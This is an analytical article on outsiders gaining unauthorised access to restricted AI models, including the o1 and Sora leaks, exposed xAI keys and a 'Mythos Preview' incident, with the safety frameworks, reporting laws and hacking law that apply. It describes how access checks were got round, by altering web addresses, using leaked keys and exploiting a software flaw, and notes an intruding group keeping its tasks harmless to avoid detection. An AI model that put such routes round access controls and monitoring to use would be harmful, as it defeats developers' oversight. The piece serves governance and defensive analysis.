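Another leak resembles the simplest version of the Mythos story. In early November 2024, users could change a parameter in a web address to reach what appeared to be the full version of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model then available only as a preview. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s o1 model leaked on Friday and it is wild* reports that this worked for about two hours. OpenAI said it had been preparing limited outside access when it "ran into an issue", which it had since fixed.

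The table compares that leak with the earlier incidents. The Mythos row assumes that Bloomberg and Anthropic described the same incident.

| Incident | Who found it | Time before the developer knew | Time from then to shut-off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1, November 2024 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | About 2 hours |
| OpenAI's Sora, November 2024 | Outsiders: the testers announced it | Not reported | Not reported | About 3 hours |
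| First xAI key, March 2025 | Outsiders: GitGuardian and Caturegli | 59 days | Less than a day | About 60 days |
| Second xAI key, July 2025 | Outsiders | Not reported | Not reported | Still working the next day |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | An outsider's tip | About 14 days | 90 minutes | About 14 days |

Only the Mythos row gives a dwell time, the time between the first unauthorised use and its discovery. The xAI figures measure how long the keys were exposed, because nobody has reported that an intruder used them. The 59 days are counted from an email to one employee, so someone at xAI may have known much earlier than the company's security staff.

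In the Mythos case, Anthropic would have shortened the two weeks of unauthorised access by less than 1% if it had ended the access the moment it received the tip.

Caturegli told KrebsOnSecurity that the first xAI leak showed weak key management and "insufficient internal monitoring". The key was exposed for two months, which supports the first criticism. This is weaker evidence for the second, because monitoring the models can't detect a leaked key until someone uses it. However, GitGuardian did test the key, and xAI is not reported to have noticed.

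An outsider raised the alarm in every incident in the table where it is known who did so. Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic's business systems is a partial exception because Anthropic says its own monitoring flagged some of the activity first. The table cannot show how often developers' own monitoring succeeds, because published incidents are a biased sample. A developer that catches an intruder within minutes has little reason to announce it, while an outsider who finds a leak often tells a journalist.

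## What developers' safety frameworks and the law require

A developer that finds outsiders using a restricted model may not have to tell anyone. Safety commitments and AI reporting laws mostly concern stolen weights and serious harm, and there is no public evidence of either in the Mythos incident. Whether the outsiders committed a crime depends partly on whose credentials they used.

### What the developers have promised

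A safety framework sets out how a developer will manage the most severe risks from its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep its classifiers, control which trusted users are exempt from them, and maintain its security against theft.

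Anthropic addresses unauthorised use most clearly in its recommendations. For more capable models, it says that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to cause a catastrophe through "unauthorized access to or modification of models". It gives stolen weights as one example, so the phrase seems to cover use of a running model too. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations regardless of what its competitors do.

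In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October 2026, Anthropic aims to harden its internal systems by July 2027 against attempts to compromise its models' weights or training. By January 2027 it hopes to have software that investigates misuse with little human help, starting with possible cyberattacks. That software might detect an intruder, but no published goal specifically covers outsiders using a restricted model. Anthropic removes some details from the public version, so the internal version may include such a goal.

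An older, non-binding Anthropic plan came closer to addressing unauthorised access. In October 2024 the company said it would assess a partner's trustworthiness and intended use before relaxing safeguards for that partner. It described vetting the partner, but not each of its contractors.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also gives more detail on weights. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, and its access controls include multi-factor authentication and approval by several people. The framework also limits "interface access" to an unreleased model's parameters to authorised personnel. That term could cover only staff and tools that can read or change the parameters, or it could also cover anyone who sends the model a prompt. On the second reading, the limit would apply to an outsider who found an unreleased model's endpoint, but it might not protect a model like GPT-6 Cyber, which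 OpenAI has released to approved customers.

OpenAI has tightened its security since it found in August 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The new measures include isolated test environments and restricted network access, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also said it would give outside testers "recommended security controls", which, as worded, are not a condition of access. The company was then updating its Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

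The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets security levels to prevent theft of model weights and has separate safeguards against misuse. A contractor who builds a website with a restricted model she isn't authorised to use can escape both, because she takes no weights and asks for nothing dangerous.

### Whether anyone can check the promises

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. These scores date from December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

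The category closest to access control is "risk treatment", which covers measures against theft and misuse and whether companies verify that those measures work. The median score there was 21%. A framework that combined the best commitment any company had made on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a good deal by adopting one another's commitments.

Stelling and colleagues criticise phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a company has kept a promise. OpenAI's framework, for example, says in its passage on interface access that the granting of access "may be monitored and logged", so OpenAI could log nothing and still comply.

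The researchers want companies to commit to measurable indicators that a control works. For a restricted model, a developer could promise to test every forbidden combination of caller and model each day, and to take the model offline if any request succeeds. Outsiders could check the test results against that promise, which they couldn't do if the developer promised only "access controls".

The scores measure what companies have written rather than what they do. A developer might keep an excellent access list but say little about it, partly to avoid helping attackers. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes internal reports on whether safeguards are effective. The company's own Safety Advisory Group reviews these reports before a model's release, so OpenAI is still checking its own work.

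*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent auditors with access to confidential information. It recommends combining periodic in-depth reviews with automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly, such as an API's behaviour and configuration. Access lists need this kind of monitoring, because an audit in March would not have covered a model that went live in April. The auditors would also be outsiders with privileged access, so the developer would have to control their accounts as carefully as an evaluator's.

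### Whether the Mythos incident had to be reported

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, three months before the incident. It gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this means any of four things:

- Someone accesses, changes or takes a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
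- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The known facts of the Mythos incident don't meet any of these definitions. The first would require a death or injury even if using a model could be considered a form of access to its weights.

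Under the second definition, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

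Suppose an outsider gets a restricted model to write an exploit, then personally directs an attack that causes $2 billion in damage. The law's provision on cyberattacks seems not to apply because a human directed the attack, and its provision on expert help covers only weapons. On a plain reading, the developer might not have to report the attack, even though hacking ability is the main reason Anthropic restricted Mythos. A court could read the law more broadly.

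New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a critical safety incident in the same four ways, so an identical incident next year would probably not be reportable there either. The deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours, and that period can begin as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. This makes it harder to gain time by delaying a formal conclusion.

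The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. These include only incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The Mythos case does not clearly fit any of these.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, comes closer to covering unauthorised access. It sets a five-day deadline for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach, and gives theft of model weights and cyberattacks as examples. According to Anthropic, contractors exploited a software flaw to get an API key. This was arguably a cybersecurity breach, but it is debatable whether it was a serious one.

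| Rule | Closest wording | Deadline | Did it cover the Mythos incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Unauthorised access to weights that results in death or injury | 15 days | No, on the known facts |
| RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours | No, and it was not yet in force |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident causing one of the listed harms | Without undue delay | Probably not |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Arguably |

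The code also treats unauthorised access as a security risk distinct from theft, so a developer can be required to prevent such access even when it isn't required to report it. In August 2026 the European Commission requested information from developers about their security practices. Such requests could reveal a weak access check before it causes a reportable incident.

Developers can also face penalties for breaking their own promises. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Because developers write the frameworks themselves, a specific promise exposes them to more legal risk than a vague one. The RAISE Act reduces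 this problem slightly by requiring developers to describe their practices "in detail".

Anthropic publicly described the incident under its voluntary policy, which calls for a Risk Report every three to six months. The public might have learned less from a report under SB 53, because such reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state will publish only anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027.

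In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended counting theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. This would close one gap, but that part of the definition would still cover only weights.

There is a good case for requiring developers to report serious unauthorised use as well. Most of the published incidents came to light through outsiders, and a regulator that hears only about disasters can't see that several developers have the same weakness. However, a programme with thousands of users may have many shared logins, and reporting each one would make the important cases hard to find. A sensible compromise would be to require a report if an unapproved person used a model restricted because it is dangerous, and either the access lasted more than a day or the developer cannot establish what the person did with it.

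### Whether guessing an address is a crime

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. Courts have struggled to decide how these terms apply when a website responds to requests from anyone.

The best-known case about guessed web addresses is *United States v. Auernheimer*. In 2010 Daniel Spitler discovered that AT&T's website displayed an iPad owner's email address if the web address contained the serial number of that iPad's SIM card. He wrote a program that tried one number after another and collected about 114,000 email addresses. Andrew Auernheimer helped him and gave the results to the news site Gawker. A New Jersey jury convicted Auernheimer in 2012, and the judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison.

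An appeals court threw out the conviction in April 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. Neither the two men nor AT&T's servers had been in New Jersey. The court therefore did not decide whether guessing the addresses was a crime, but it remarked, while discussing a related New Jersey law, that the trial had produced no evidence that the program breached a password or other technical barrier.

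The Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that a Georgia police sergeant had not exceeded his authorised access when he used his own login to look up a number plate in exchange for money. His department's rules forbade this, but the Court found no violation because he was entitled to obtain information from that database. It described the test as "gates-up-or-down", under which a person either can or cannot enter a computer system, or a particular area within it.

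The Court left open whether only technical barriers can limit a person's authorised access, or whether a rule in a contract can too. This matters when a restricted model has no access check. If only technical barriers count, a contractor who requests a model she wasn't assigned and gets a response has arguably not bypassed any barrier. If contracts also count, her assignment to other models may be enough to put the restricted one off limits.

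A missing access check can also make it harder to prove intent, because the user can say they took the endpoint's response as permission. The Mythos group would have had trouble making this argument if, as Bloomberg's source said, it chose harmless tasks partly to avoid detection.

Using another person's credentials makes the prosecution's case much stronger, because the user got past an access restriction by posing as someone else. In *United States v. Nosal*, a federal appeals court held in 2016 that former employees of a recruitment firm, who had lost their own access, acted without authorisation when they used a current employee's login with her consent. The court reasoned that she could not give permission that the firm had withdrawn. A dissenting judge feared that this reasoning could criminalise innocent password sharing. The Discord group's situation differs somewhat, because its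 members had apparently never had access for Anthropic to withdraw. But a contractor's consent would probably not have protected them, and using a key obtained through a software flaw would be even harder to defend.

Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform any function in order to gain access that they know is unauthorised, whether or not they defeat a security measure.

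Two cases show how broad the UK offence of unauthorised access is. In 1999 the House of Lords considered the case of an American Express employee whose computer account let her open any customer's records, although her job covered only those assigned to her. It held that permission to see some records did not authorise her to see others of the same kind. A contractor who tries a model outside her assignment is in a similar position. In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, after he altered the web address of a charity's donation site to test whether it was genuine. The judge fined him despite accepting that he meant no harm.

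| What the person did | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed an address that needs no login | Unsettled, and a weak case if gates must be technical | An offence if they knew they lacked permission |
| Used their own login for a model outside their assignment | Depends on whether a contract can be a gate | Probably an offence if they knew the limits |
| Used someone else's login or key without the developer's permission | A strong case | An offence if they knew they lacked permission |

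### Protecting researchers who report openings

A researcher usually has to use a leaked key or unlisted endpoint to confirm that it works, just as an intruder would. GitGuardian learned that xAI's key was still active by using it. If researchers risk prosecution for such tests, some will not report what they find, and developers will miss warnings from one of their main sources.

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 contained no defence for researchers as of December 2025, when the security minister Dan Jarvis said the government was looking at adding one.

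Developers can remove much of the legal risk to researchers by giving permission in advance. Under OpenAI's vulnerability disclosure policy, which accompanied its bug bounty programme in 2023, the company considers research that follows its rules to be authorised under anti-hacking laws. A researcher who breaks those rules can lose this protection, so the details matter. Anthropic and Cathedral, for instance, disagreed over whether the start-up had disclosed everything it did during its October intrusion.

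The argument against broad protection is that almost any intruder can claim to be a researcher. The Mythos group's source said its members were only curious, and a developer cannot easily disprove that. An intruder may also do harm before reporting anything. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend targeted safe harbours that protect only people who follow established good practice and do not shield harmful conduct from legal consequences.

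For restricted models, the rules could be quite strict without preventing useful research. They could let a researcher send one harmless request to confirm that an address or key works, provided the researcher then stops, reports it within a day and shares it with no one else. Such rules would probably allow GitGuardian's test of the xAI key, but they would not allow someone to spend two weeks building websites without reporting the access to the developer.

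Researchers also need someone to report to, and GitGuardian struggled to find that person at xAI. When developers release a new frontier model, SB 53 now requires them to publish a contact method, but it does not require that messages reach the security team.
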